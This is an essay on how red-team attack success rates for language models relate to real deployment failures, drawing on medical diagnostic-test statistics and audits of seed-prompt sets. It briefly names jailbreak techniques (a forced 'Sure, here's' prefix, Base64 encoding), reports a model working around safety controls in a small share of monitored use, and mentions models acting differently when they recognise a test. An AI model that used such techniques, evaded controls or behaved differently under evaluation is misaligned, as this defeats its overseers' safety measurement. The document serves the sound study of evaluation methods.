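# Whether red-team success rates generalize to the requests a deployed model receives

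## What an attack success rate measures

Red-teaming is attacking a system to find its weaknesses. With large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, it mostly means writing prompts to draw out something the developer wants the model to withhold, such as instructions for a weapon or a convincing fake news story. Developers red-team their models before release, and academic groups do it to compare models and methods of attack. Both usually summarize the results as one number, the attack success rate. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming, 66 of which report this rate.

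Without an assumption about how a red team's prompts relate to the requests users send, an attack success rate doesn't show how often a model will fail in use. A model that fails on 20% of the test prompts may not fail on 20% of users' harmful requests, and it may not even fail more often in use than a model that failed on 10% of the test prompts.

### From a harmful request to a rate

A test starts from a list of seed prompts, each of which plainly states one harmful request, such as a request for help creating a phishing website. The attack is whatever the red team then does to get the model to comply. The red team might append an instruction to begin the answer with "Sure, here's", encode the request in Base64 (a way of writing text as a string of letters and digits), or change the settings the model uses to generate output. A jailbreak is an attack that gets past the model's safety training.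 Some tests skip the attack and send the seed prompts as they are.

The model may refuse, comply, or do something in between, and a judge decides whether the output counts as a successful attack, meaning a failure of the model. The judge can be a person but is more often software. Among the papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 39 used a trained classifier, 35 used another language model, 14 searched the output for stock refusal phrases, and 13 used human annotators; papers often combined these methods. The methods apply different criteria. In one of the review's examples, a model under attack is asked for fake news, writes an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla, and adds that it is false. A phrase search finds no refusal and counts this as a successful attack, although a human annotator may well judge it harmless.

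The attack success rate is the share of attack goals in the test set for which the judge counts the model's output as a failure within a stated number of attempts. In most tests, each goal is a seed prompt. If a red team tries fifty disguises on one seed prompt and one works, that usually counts as one success out of one goal, rather than one out of fifty attempts.

A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless. Testers therefore also measure over-refusal, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines as refusing to respond to benign prompts. They use a separate set of harmless requests for this, and a model can do well on one measure and worse on the other. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 rarely over-refused harmless requests on sensitive topics but gave undesirable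 answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

### Finding failures and counting them

One example is enough to show that a model can produce working malware, however odd the prompt was. Red-teaming is good at finding such examples. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, expresses its value as a likelihood ratio, the factor by which a result should change one's odds. Let ε be the chance that the procedure reports a failure when the model is incapable of it. A reproduced failure then multiplies the odds that the model is capable of it by 1/ε, or 100 if ε is 1%. A run that finds no failure barely changes those odds, because it would probably have missed a rare failure anyway. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise says that finding no risks does not show that the risks are low, particularly if the red team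 had limited access or resources.

When the task is instead to estimate how often a failure happens, it matters a great deal how unusual the prompt is. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that a search optimised to find bad behaviour can turn up instances too rare ever to occur in practice, and can also miss bad behaviour by searching in the wrong place. A good red-teamer concentrates on prompts likely to produce failures, so the share of attempts that succeed is a poor guide to how common the failures are among ordinary users.

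### The rate as an estimate of something

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that an attack success rate is an estimate, and that red-teamers seldom specify what it estimates. They draw an analogy with clinical trials. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on standard care. Those percentages describe the patients in the trial, but doctors care about future patients, so the figures matter to them only as estimates of survival in a wider population.

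Their proposal is to define the target by three things. The success criteria, $s$, are the rule that fixes which outputs really are undesirable, given the seed prompt. The goal distribution, $\mathcal{D}$, assigns a probability to every harmful request that could come up. The conditions cover what the attacker knows, has and may do, and how many tries are allowed. For a single try, with $L$ as the model and $\tau$ as the attack, the quantity to be estimated is

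$$\alpha = \Pr_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\, s(L(\tau(P));\, P) = 1 \,\big]$$

In words: draw one harmful request $P$ at random from $\mathcal{D}$, apply the attack, collect the model's output and check it against the true criteria. $\alpha$ is the probability that the output is a failure. The measured rate is what remains after two substitutions. A finite list of $n$ seed prompts takes the place of $\mathcal{D}$, and a judge $J$, which makes mistakes, takes the place of $s$:

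$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(L(\tau(P_i));\, P_i)$$

$\alpha$ changes when the criteria, the goals or the conditions change, even if the model stays the same. Kaur therefore says that a harm rate is not a property of the model. In an experiment reported in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) kept the attacking model and the attack method fixed and varied only the written instructions that the attacker received. They rewrote five real sets of instructions into 45 versions and launched 22,500 attacks on five models. Instructions that included examples of harm were associated with higher success rates, and instructions that spelled out a definition of harm were associated with lower ones. Two red teams could therefore test the same model for the same kind of harm and report different rates because their instructions were worded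 differently.

### Which requests a curated set stands for

Sampling error is easy to calculate. AdvBench, a widely used set, has 520 prompts. Kaur calculates that if a model fails on none of 520 prompts, its failure rate is below 0.57% with 95% confidence, provided the prompts are roughly independent. But that bound applies only to a population from which the prompts are a random sample, and there may be no such population, because the prompts in a curated set were written or selected on purpose.

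Ordinary benchmarks have a milder version of this problem. *New Report*, a February 2026 report on evaluation statistics from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy over the wider universe of similar questions. The second has wider margins of error, and two models can differ significantly on the first but not on the second. This correction is useful but incomplete, because "similar questions" are roughly the ones the same people would have written if they had kept going. For a red-team set, that means more attacks of the same kind, which still don't represent the requests a deployed chatbot receives.

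OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports scores on conversations taken from real use, but OpenAI built the set around cases that its existing models were handling badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The card also includes a set of prompts that attacker models wrote to jailbreak earlier GPT models. Those older models do worse on it, as OpenAI expected. A set of attacks aimed at one model will tend to make that model look bad, so the gap between it and its successor reflects both real improvement and how the prompts were chosen.

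The same problem affects comparisons between topics. If a model fails on more "adult content" prompts than "hate" prompts, the adult content prompts may just be easier for an attacker to succeed with, or they may include some that no model should refuse, as an audit of such lists found. Chouldechova and colleagues note that the comparison would have a clear meaning if the goal distribution for each topic were the distribution of harmful prompts that real users send to the deployed system. A difference in rates would then be a difference in how the system behaves in typical use.

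Even a perfect score on a red-team test guarantees nothing about a model's performance in deployment unless something links the test requests to the ones the model receives. Kaur shows this with a hypothetical model that fails on every request of one kind and on no others. If that kind makes up almost none of the test and almost all of the traffic, the test will find few or no failures, but the deployed model will fail nearly every time. Nobody thinks real models are like this, but ruling this case out requires an assumption about requests that a larger test of the same kind would not justify.

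### The weighted sum

One can write the link down. Sort requests into groups, or strata, and let $w_k$ be the share of requests in group $k$ and $f_k$ the model's failure rate within it. The overall failure rate is

$$F = \sum_k w_k f_k$$

In both a test set and production traffic (the conversations a deployed model has with its real users), the overall failure rate depends on each group's share of the requests and the failure rate within that group. The two overall rates can differ because the shares differ, because the failure rates within the groups differ, or both.

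In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) propose computing one term of this sum at a time, by multiplying a model's failure rate on a topic by how common the topic is in real use. For Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, they took refusal rates from a benchmark called AIR 2024 and prevalence from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The model failed to refuse 2.2% of self-harm prompts and 4.9% of hate prompts, so its failure rate was about twice as high for hate. Self-harm requests made up 0.05% of the conversations and hate requests 0.14%. Multiplying the two rates gives about 11 failures per million queries for self-harm and 69 for hate, about six times as many. Using the benchmark's $f_k$ assumes that its self-harm prompts, most of them written by a language model and reviewed by people, are about as hard to handle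 as the ones users send, but users' prompts could be harder or easier.

### Two invented models

Weighting can do more than widen a gap between success rates. This example uses invented numbers for two models and two kinds of harmful request. Direct requests state plainly what the user wants, and disguised requests hide it behind a jailbreak.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on direct requests | 1% | 3% |
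| Failure rate on disguised requests | 50% | 20% |
| Failure rate on a test set split evenly | 25.5% | 11.5% |
| Failures per million requests in traffic | 15 | 32 |

The test set weights the two kinds of request equally, so A scores 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 50% = 25.5%, and B scores 11.5%. Anyone choosing by attack success rate would choose B. Suppose that a million requests from real users include 1,000 direct harmful requests and 10 disguised ones. A fails on 10 direct requests and 5 disguised ones, for a total of 15, while B fails on 30 direct requests and 2 disguised ones, for a total of 32. The ranking reverses even though each model fails on each kind of request at the same rate as in the test.

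The two models fail equally often when disguised requests make up 6.25% of harmful requests. They make up about 1% in the invented traffic and 50% in the test set. With direct requests held at 1,000, disguised requests would have to rise from 10 to about 67 per million for the models to tie, which might happen if a jailbreak became popular. Even without that rise, A is not clearly the better model to deploy. If the people who disguise their requests are also the ones who would act on the answers, B's 2 failures on disguised requests against A's 5 may matter more than the total.

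Rankings do change in real data when the quantity they are based on changes. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that the relative safety of several models could change when they were compared by how many prompts produced at least one harmful output among thousands of samples. This result is related to the invented case but doesn't confirm it, because the number of attempts changed rather than the mix of requests.

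### Failures out of what?

Accurate failure rates for the same invented model can also differ widely, depending on whether one divides failures by the number of test prompts, harmful requests in traffic (1,010 here) or all requests.

| Failures as a share of | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Test prompts | 25.5% | 11.5% |
| Harmful requests in traffic | 1.5% | 3.2% |
| All requests in traffic | 0.0015% | 0.0032% |

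From the top row to the bottom, A's figure shrinks by a factor of 17,000 and B's by about 3,600. Going from test prompts to harmful requests changes the mix of prompts and reverses the ranking. Going from harmful requests to all requests divides both figures by the same factor, about 990, so it cannot change the ranking. However, a rate per million requests falls if users start asking for more recipes, even if the model stays the same. This rate is useful to an operator who wants to know how many failures to expect, while a rate per harmful request better describes how the model behaves when somebody asks for something harmful.

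Over-refusal is measured as a share of harmless requests, which make up 998,990 of the million requests in the invented traffic. If model A refused 0.1% of them, it would produce about 1,000 needless refusals alongside its 15 harmful answers.

Published figures use all of these denominators, sometimes within one document. Besides its results on sets of harmful and harmless prompts, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, in internal use, worked around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. The denominator there is all monitored output, so the figure is not comparable to a jailbreak rate. A rate per prompt can also differ from a rate per response. Kaur gives the example of Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 test prompts drew a response worse than a fixed refusal. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and Anthropic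 did not publish how many of those were bad. The rate per prompt is therefore 1.2%, but the rate per response, which is closer to what a user experiences, is unknown.

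## How patient selection changes test accuracy in medicine

Clinical epidemiologists, who study how well tests and treatments work in groups of patients, have dealt with a similar problem since the 1970s. A new diagnostic test would do very well in its first study, then prove much less accurate when doctors used it on their own patients. One of the main reasons was that the patients in the first study were often either plainly ill or plainly well, while doctors mostly need tests for people whose condition is unclear.

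### What a positive result means

Sensitivity is the probability that a person with the disease tests positive, and specificity is the probability that a person without it tests negative. Prevalence is the share of the people tested who have the disease. A doctor looking at a positive result wants a fourth number, the positive predictive value, which is the probability that a person who tests positive really has the disease. (The negative predictive value is the counterpart for negative results.) With $Se$ for sensitivity, $Sp$ for specificity and $p$ for prevalence,

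$$\text{PPV} = \frac{Se \cdot p}{Se \cdot p + (1-Sp)(1-p)}$$

If a test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and half the people tested have the disease, a positive result is right 90% of the time. If 1% have it, a positive result is right about 8% of the time, because false positives among the healthy 99% far outnumber the true positives.

A test's sensitivity and specificity change with the case mix, meaning the severity of patients' disease, their symptoms and their other conditions. Doctors often treat both measures as fixed and assume that only prevalence varies from place to place. If they combine the sensitivity and specificity from a study with their local prevalence, the predictive value they calculate can therefore be wrong, even if the study was sound. Older papers call this variation spectrum bias, but Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests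 for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, prefer "spectrum effect" because a test's performance really varies between groups of patients.

They illustrate it with a hypothetical primary care doctor who is considering a new test for bacterial infection in patients with upper respiratory symptoms. About 10% of these patients have such an infection. In the first of two published studies, researchers compared 40 infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 controls from its orthopaedic clinic, and found a sensitivity and specificity of 97%. In the second, researchers tested a cross-section of the general population and found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. For every 1,000 patients the doctor tests, the two studies predict the following:

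| | Using the first study | Using the second study |
|---|---|---|
| Infected, positive result | 97 | 72 |
| Infected, negative result | 3 | 28 |
| Not infected, positive result | 27 | 72 |
| Not infected, negative result | 873 | 828 |
| Probability that a positive result is right | 78% | 50% |

Both columns use the correct prevalence, so the doctor has already made the standard adjustment. The first column is still wrong for these patients because its sensitivity and specificity come from a group in which infected and uninfected people were much easier to tell apart. It also understates the chance that a patient with a negative result is infected, giving 0.3% where the second column gives 3.3%.

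### Why borderline patients matter

Most diseases have no sharp natural cutoff. Fasting blood glucose, for example, varies continuously, and doctors diagnose diabetes at 7.0 mmol/L and above. Each patient has a true value, $x$, but the doctor sees only a measurement of it, which contains some error. A patient whose true value is 7.1 can easily measure 6.9 and go undiagnosed, while a patient whose true value is 12 will almost never measure below 7.0.

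If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the chance of missing a patient whose true value $x$ is above the cut-off $c$ is

$$m(x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{c-x}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution. This chance is close to one half just above the cut-off and falls quickly with distance from it. A study's sensitivity is one minus the average of $m(x)$ over the diseased patients who happen to be in it. Here is an invented example with a cut-off of 7.0 and a $\sigma$ of 0.5.

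| True glucose (mmol/L) | Chance of a miss | Share of diabetic patients in a hospital study | Share in a screening study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2 | 34% | 10% | 60% |
| 8.0 | 2% | 20% | 30% |
| 10.0 | almost zero | 70% | 10% |

Sensitivity is 96% in the hospital and 79% in the screening study. The measuring device is the same in both, and so is its chance of missing any given patient. Only the shares of each kind of patient differ, like the weights in the sum for a model's failure rate. Specificity likewise falls when a study includes many healthy people whose true values are just below the cut-off of 7.

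Usher-Smith and colleagues ran simulations of this kind. In one, they kept the cut-off fixed and shifted the whole population's values up or down, which changed the prevalence. As the disease became rarer, sensitivity fell and specificity rose, each varying by about 30%. This happened because when few people have the disease, most of those who do are just above the cut-off, while most healthy people are well below it.

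Another simulation used a population with two separate humps, one of mostly healthy people and one of clearly ill people. At a prevalence of 20%, the test had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 99%, compared with 85% and 95% in the single-hump population at the same prevalence. The two-humped population resembles what researchers get when they recruit patients from a hospital and healthy controls from the community. Epidemiologists call this a case-control design because it samples cases and controls separately.

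Prevalence alone does not change a test's sensitivity, because sensitivity is calculated only among people who have the disease. If a researcher doubles the number of healthy people in a study and recruits them the same way, both sensitivity and specificity should stay the same. When accuracy does change with prevalence, the usual explanation is that places with more disease also have a different mix of patients. For example, a rheumatologist sees more cases of rheumatoid arthritis than a family doctor does, and more severe ones.

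Hard cases also arise when patients without the disease being tested for have a different condition that sets off the test. Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013), in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, discuss a blood test for acute heart failure, B-type natriuretic peptide, in emergency patients who were short of breath. Of the 842 patients who did not have acute heart failure, 72 had a chronic weakness of the heart but were breathless for some other reason, such as bronchitis. Their peptide level averaged 346 pg/mL, compared with 110 for the rest. The test's specificity was 76% with these 72 patients included and would have been about 82% without them. They belonged in the study because emergency doctors would order the test for patients like them.

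### The same test on different patients

In *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* (1978), the physicians David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein asked why so many diagnostic tests had seemed promising at first but proved worthless. In the investigations they reviewed, researchers had studied too narrow a range of diseased and healthy people, and had sometimes let the test result influence the diagnosis they used to check the test.

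Jaeschke, Guyatt and Sackett, in *Users' Guides to the Medical Literature*, give the example of carcinoembryonic antigen, a protein in the blood. Researchers measured it in 36 people with known advanced cancer of the colon or rectum and found raised levels in 35 of them, a sensitivity of 97%. Levels were much lower in normal people, so the test looked promising for diagnosis and perhaps for screening. Later researchers tried it on patients with earlier cancers, other cancers and other bowel disorders. Its accuracy fell sharply, and doctors stopped using it for diagnosis and screening. Jaeschke and colleagues remark that almost any test can distinguish healthy people from severely ill ones, so a study that shows only this doesn't show whether the test is useful.

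The cancer studies differed in more than their patients, so it's unclear how much of the collapse came from the case mix. *Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests* (1992) shows the effect of case mix more clearly because it holds nearly everything else constant. The researchers enrolled 366 consecutive adults who needed a urine test at one urban emergency department and walk-in clinic. Before testing, the treating clinician recorded each patient's symptoms and estimated the probability of a urinary tract infection. Laboratory staff who did not know these estimates then ran a rapid dipstick test on each sample and grew a culture to determine whether there was an infection.

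Among the 107 patients whose estimated probability of infection was above 50%, who had many typical symptoms, the dipstick had a sensitivity of 0.92, meaning it missed about 8 of every 100 infections. Among the other 259 patients, its sensitivity was 0.56, so it missed about 44 of every 100. The 95% confidence intervals did not overlap (the lower end was 0.82 for the first group, and the upper end was 0.79 for the second). The dipstick therefore works badly for patients about whom the doctor is unsure, even though the doctor needs the test more for them than for patients already suspected of having an infection.

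Researchers can also exclude hard cases unintentionally. Kohn and colleagues compare studies of emergency doctors who used bedside ultrasound to look for blood clots in the leg. Two studies with a combined 146 patients found a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 95%. Both enrolled patients who were convenient to include and may have left out those with ambiguous scans. A third study enrolled 183 consecutive patients and required the doctor to call every scan positive or negative. It found a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 89%.

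### How large the effect is

To compare many tests at once, researchers combine sensitivity and specificity into the diagnostic odds ratio,

$$\text{DOR} = \frac{Se}{1-Se} \times \frac{Sp}{1-Sp}$$

A test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity has a diagnostic odds ratio of 4 × 4 = 16. The relative diagnostic odds ratio divides the diagnostic odds ratio in studies with some design feature by the one in studies without it. A value above 1 means that studies with the feature make tests look more accurate.

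*Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests* (Lijmer, Mol and colleagues, 1999) examined 184 studies of 218 tests. Diagnostic odds ratios were 3.0 times as high (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5) in studies with a diseased group and a separate control group as in studies of ordinary clinical patients. For a test whose true sensitivity and specificity are both 80%, tripling the odds ratio is equivalent to reporting about 87% for both. Studies that didn't describe their patients also tended to overestimate accuracy, inflating the odds ratio by a factor of 1.4.

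The most extreme version of the design compares severe cases with healthy people. *Spectrum bias*, an entry in the online Catalog of Bias, cites a review of meta-analyses that estimated the relative diagnostic odds ratio of such studies at 4.9, enough to raise sensitivity and specificity from 80% each to about 90%. The confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37.3, which is compatible with a very large effect or none. It was this wide because only 5 of the 487 studies in the review used the design, and they covered just two tests. The overestimate was severe for a laboratory test for bacterial infection and much smaller for a questionnaire about alcohol. Other case-control designs gave estimates similar to those from studies of ordinary patients, which is hard to reconcile with the threefold effect that Lijmer and colleagues found.

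The same review found a selection effect in the opposite direction. When researchers enrolled patients because a doctor had referred them for the test, rather than because of their symptoms, the relative diagnostic odds ratio was 0.5 (interval 0.3 to 0.9). That would lower 80% accuracy to about 74%. The effect may occur because doctors send obvious cases straight to treatment and don't order the test for people who are obviously well, which leaves the difficult cases.

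Another way to look for the spectrum effect is to check whether accuracy changes with prevalence. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which had a statistically significant association between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. In the studies of one kind of CT scan for blood clots in the lung, estimated sensitivity rose from 69% to 98% and specificity fell from 97% to 58% as prevalence went from 25% to 82%. But in other meta-analyses, accuracy hardly changed.

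The largest body of evidence comes from 6,909 accuracy studies in Cochrane reviews, excluding case-control studies. Sensitivity was higher and specificity lower where the disease was more common, as the simulation with a shifting population predicts. In the quarter of studies with the highest prevalence, the odds of a correct result were 1.47 times those in the lowest quarter for people with the disease, and 0.47 times for people without it. A test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in the lowest quarter would have about 85% and 81% in the highest. These are only associations, and an imperfect reference standard (the method that settles who really has the disease) could produce some of them. The reviews also disagree on which measure is affected more. *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* reports generally stronger effects on sensitivity, whereas the 23 meta-analyses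 showed a consistent pattern only for specificity.

Sometimes the effect doesn't appear. In *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pooled nine studies of a test that detects the bacterium's DNA in spinal tissue, and found a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of almost 100%. They then dropped the four studies with obvious control groups. Sensitivity should have fallen if those studies had inflated it, but it was 80%, with a specificity of 99%. The confidence interval for sensitivity in the remaining five studies ran from 59% to 92%, so the analysis could have missed a moderate effect. Still, the result is plausible for this kind of test. A patient without tuberculosis should have no tuberculosis DNA to find, however similar their back pain is to that of a patient who has it, so the choice of patients should have little effect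 on specificity.

If we know how a study's patients differ from the patients of interest, we can predict the direction of the effect but not its size. A correction factor from one test can't safely be applied to another.

### Refusal as a diagnostic test

Deciding whether to refuse a request resembles diagnosis, because a language model has no direct access to the user's purpose and has to respond based on how the text looks.

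| Diagnosis | Language model |
|---|---|
| Disease | Harmful request |
| Positive result | Refusal |
| Sensitivity | Share of harmful requests that the model refuses |
| Specificity | Share of harmless requests that the model answers |
| Prevalence | Harmful share of all requests |
| Positive predictive value | Share of refusals that were justified |

If the judge counts every answer to a harmful request as a failure, the attack success rate with one attempt per goal is one minus the sensitivity. The over-refusal rate is one minus the specificity. The comparison is less natural with many attempts per goal, which is like testing a patient fifty times and declaring the patient healthy if any result is negative.

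As in medicine, prevalence affects how many positive results are correct. In the invented traffic described earlier, model A refused 995 harmful requests and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about half of its refusals were justified, even though its specificity was 99.9%. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, nearly all of its refusals would be justified.

Most safety testing of models follows a case-control design, with harmful prompts from one collection and harmless prompts from another. This design is also common in medical AI. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) notes that developers of image-reading algorithms typically begin with case-control data, which separates patients cleanly into diseased and healthy and can inflate measured performance.

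The designer of a prompt set decides how many borderline cases it contains. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) uses 300 requests on ten topics, graded into five levels of harm. Each topic has ten requests at the middle level and five at each of the others, so a third of the set is at the middle level. This choice is reasonable, but it isn't based on how often users send such requests. The most harmful level consists of prompts from AdvBench. A team that tests a model on AdvBench alone, without adding any attack, is therefore testing at the most harmful end of that scale, much like the researchers who measured carcinoembryonic antigen in patients with advanced cancer.

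Blatant prompts should therefore make a model look better at refusing harmful requests than it is in use, where some harmful requests are vague or mixed with legitimate ones. Skilled attacks should make it look worse, because few users work as hard as a red team to get past a refusal. So whether a red-team success rate overstates or understates the failure rate in use depends on which kind of prompt dominates the set.

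Refusal rates on harmless prompts can differ widely between test sets. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six current models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on public prompts, and counted a refusal only when two judge models agreed on it. The models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the prompts in XSTest and between 15.2% and 45.2% of those in FalseReject. Both sets contain prompts that look unsafe but are supposed to be safe to answer. In diagnostic terms, the models' specificity was at least 97% on XSTest and 55% to 85% on FalseReject. On sets of harmful prompts, they refused 59.7% to 98.4%. Case mix may not fully explain the difference between XSTest and FalseReject. XSTest dates from 2023, so developers have had years to train against prompts like those in it, and some people would probably want a model to refuse a few of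 the FalseReject prompts.

Knowing the direction of a bias is useful even when its size is unknown. Kohn and colleagues point out that if a test gives many false positives even when the controls are healthy medical students, it will have a serious problem with real patients. By the same reasoning, a model that answers many blatantly harmful prompts will probably also answer many subtler ones. If a capable red team rarely succeeds, ordinary users who ask for the same things will probably rarely succeed either. This second inference assumes that an attack never makes a request easier to refuse, which may be false for some disguises, since a bizarre prompt can itself look suspicious. Neither inference helps with a model that refuses every blatant prompt, or with one that often complies with expert attackers, because in those cases the bias is in the same direction as the finding.

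### Where the comparison weakens

Whether a request is harmful depends on a developer's policy, and policies differ, whereas an infection is in the patient's body whether or not a doctor diagnoses it. Some medical categories also depend on a decision. In England and Wales, a national institute chose the ten-year cardiovascular risk of 10% that doctors use to decide whether to offer statins. The tuberculosis review shows how much a definition can affect measured accuracy. When Ye and colleagues counted only patients with a positive bacterial culture as diseased, in a partly different group of studies, sensitivity rose from 77% to 94% and specificity fell from almost 100% to 62%. These changes are far larger than the ones from dropping the control groups. They probably arose because culture misses many real cases, which then count as false positives when the DNA test detects them.

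Language models have no reference test like a biopsy to settle whether a response was correct. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) compared models on generated scenarios where their responses disagreed strongly. OpenAI's o3 flatly refused sensitive and risky requests significantly more often than the other models, while Claude models tended to decline more softly and explain why. Some of the refusals were clear mistakes, but others may have been correct under one developer's rules and needless under another's. In those cases, whether the refusal raises or lowers a model's measured accuracy depends on who labelled the prompt.

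Another difference is that medical tests tend to miss mild cases, because mild disease lies near the cut-off, whereas an extremely harmful request can still be hard to spot. In the glucose example, a borderline request corresponds to a patient whose true value is close to the cut-off. A jailbreak leaves the true value high but lowers the measurement, as if the patient had tampered with the sample. Results on borderline requests are therefore weak evidence of how a model will handle disguised ones, and adding more borderline prompts to a test set doesn't make up for leaving out disguised ones.

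People who disguise their requests also learn from the results. A user whose request is refused can reword it and try again, or tell others which wording worked, whereas a patient's symptoms don't change in response to a dipstick result. The mix of requests therefore depends partly on the model. A new model that resists last year's popular jailbreak will receive less of that jailbreak and more of whatever replaces it, so the shares measured in the old model's traffic won't quite match the new model's. Medicine has a weak counterpart in referral, where earlier test results help determine which patients get the next test, but nobody in that process is trying to evade the test.

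Finally, a language model, unlike a dipstick, can sometimes recognise or reason about being tested, which its developers call evaluation awareness. People who read scans might also behave differently if they know that the scans are a test set. The spectrum effect concerns which cases a study includes, and researchers can reduce it by sampling patients or requests in better proportions. Better proportions won't help if a model refuses a request in a test but answers the identical request from a user, because the failure rate measured for that kind of request is wrong.

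## Audits of red-team datasets and their seed prompts

The seed prompts in a curated set correspond to the patients in a diagnostic study. Researchers can audit the prompts by reading them and finding out how each was selected. Several groups have done this for AdvBench and HarmBench, two of the most widely used sets, and for newer sets that borrow from them.

### How prompts get into a set

Few seed prompts come from users. In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 open safety datasets published up to December 2024 and found very few that contain natural conversations between people and models. About half of the sets are hand-written, mostly by the researchers who published them. Another 18% were built from sentence templates, and of the 102 sets released since 2023, 21 consist entirely of text from a language model. Of the 59 sets published in 2024, 34 took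 some or all of their prompts from older sets, so a flaw in a popular set can spread to later ones.

A researcher who writes prompts by hand often starts from a list of forbidden topics, such as a developer's usage policy, and writes requests that clearly violate it. Models usually refuse such requests, which lowers the attack success rate, at least when the red team sends the prompts unaltered. If the researcher strays into requests that touch a forbidden topic without breaking any rule, the rate rises because models answer them.

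Personal judgment affects red-team results even when the prompts already exist. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who make or reuse red-team datasets. One had sampled mostly requests about illegal activity, which he considered more serious than fake news about celebrities. Another had deleted 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench because their labels didn't match his understanding of copyright. Both decisions are defensible, but they change the measured success rate.

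Generating prompts with a language model is cheaper, but Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) found in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that such prompts tend to be repetitive, badly posed, unanswerable or not really forbidden. In one, the user asks whether they have cancer "based on these symptoms" but lists no symptoms. In another, the user asks for ideas for using marijuana edibles, which are legal in many places and which GPT-4 readily discussed. Prompts that aren't really forbidden raise the measured success rate. Unanswerable prompts can lower it if the judge looks for usable harmful content, or raise it if the judge counts anything other than a refusal as a success.

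Some researchers also choose prompts by how earlier models responded. Keeping the prompts that models failed on raises the success rate, and keeping the ones they refused lowers it. Souly and colleagues kept a prompt in StrongREJECT only if the latest models from the major developers refused it. This makes sense for comparing jailbreaks, because a jailbreak deserves no credit for an answer the model would have given without it.

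### An audit of 160 "harmful" prompts

Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, took more care over their prompts than most. They merged the usage policies of Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft into one policy with 16 categories of violation, and collected ten prompts for each category, some from earlier sets and some from a language model. Two people then checked that every prompt fit its category.

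As a baseline, Chu and colleagues sent the 160 prompts to eight models without any attack. The unaltered prompts "succeeded" 31% of the time on Llama 2 7B Chat, the lowest rate, and 52% of the time on Vicuna 7B, the highest. In some categories, such as adult content, the rate was between 80% and 94%.

Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts to find out whether these models were very unsafe or something was wrong with the prompts. The adult content prompts include a request for tips on using adult dating apps and a question about how the paid subscription model of adult websites works. They could find no reasonable reading of the providers' policies that forbids answering these.

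They then checked each of the ten prompts on political activities against the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force when Chu and colleagues ran their tests. That policy forbade political campaigning and lobbying, including producing campaign material aimed at particular demographic groups. Only one prompt would clearly break the policy if a model complied. Seven were borderline, and two were clearly not violations.

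Most of the problems came from how the prompts were phrased. Many ask whether the model *can* do something without giving the details it would need. Llama 3 requested more information when asked whether it could generate policy proposals for a candidate. Another prompt never mentions politics, and Llama 3 interpreted it as being about a marketing campaign. The only clear violation is a prompt asking how to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages, which Llama 3 refused.

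Chu and colleagues reported that attacks in this category succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's explicit ban on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues call that conclusion misleading, which seems right. Their own verdicts on the prompts are also debatable, since OpenAI's policy forbade "facilitating" these activities too, and a strict reader could count even generic campaign advice as facilitation. Chu and colleagues' two checkers had approved all ten prompts. If careful readers can disagree about eight or nine prompts in ten, much of the measured failure rate in this category depends on who judges the prompts.

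A little algebra shows how much harmless prompts could matter. Let $h$ be the share of prompts that a model ought to answer, and $f$ its failure rate on the rest. If the model answers all the harmless ones, and the judge counts those answers as failures, the measured rate is

$$r = h + (1-h)f$$

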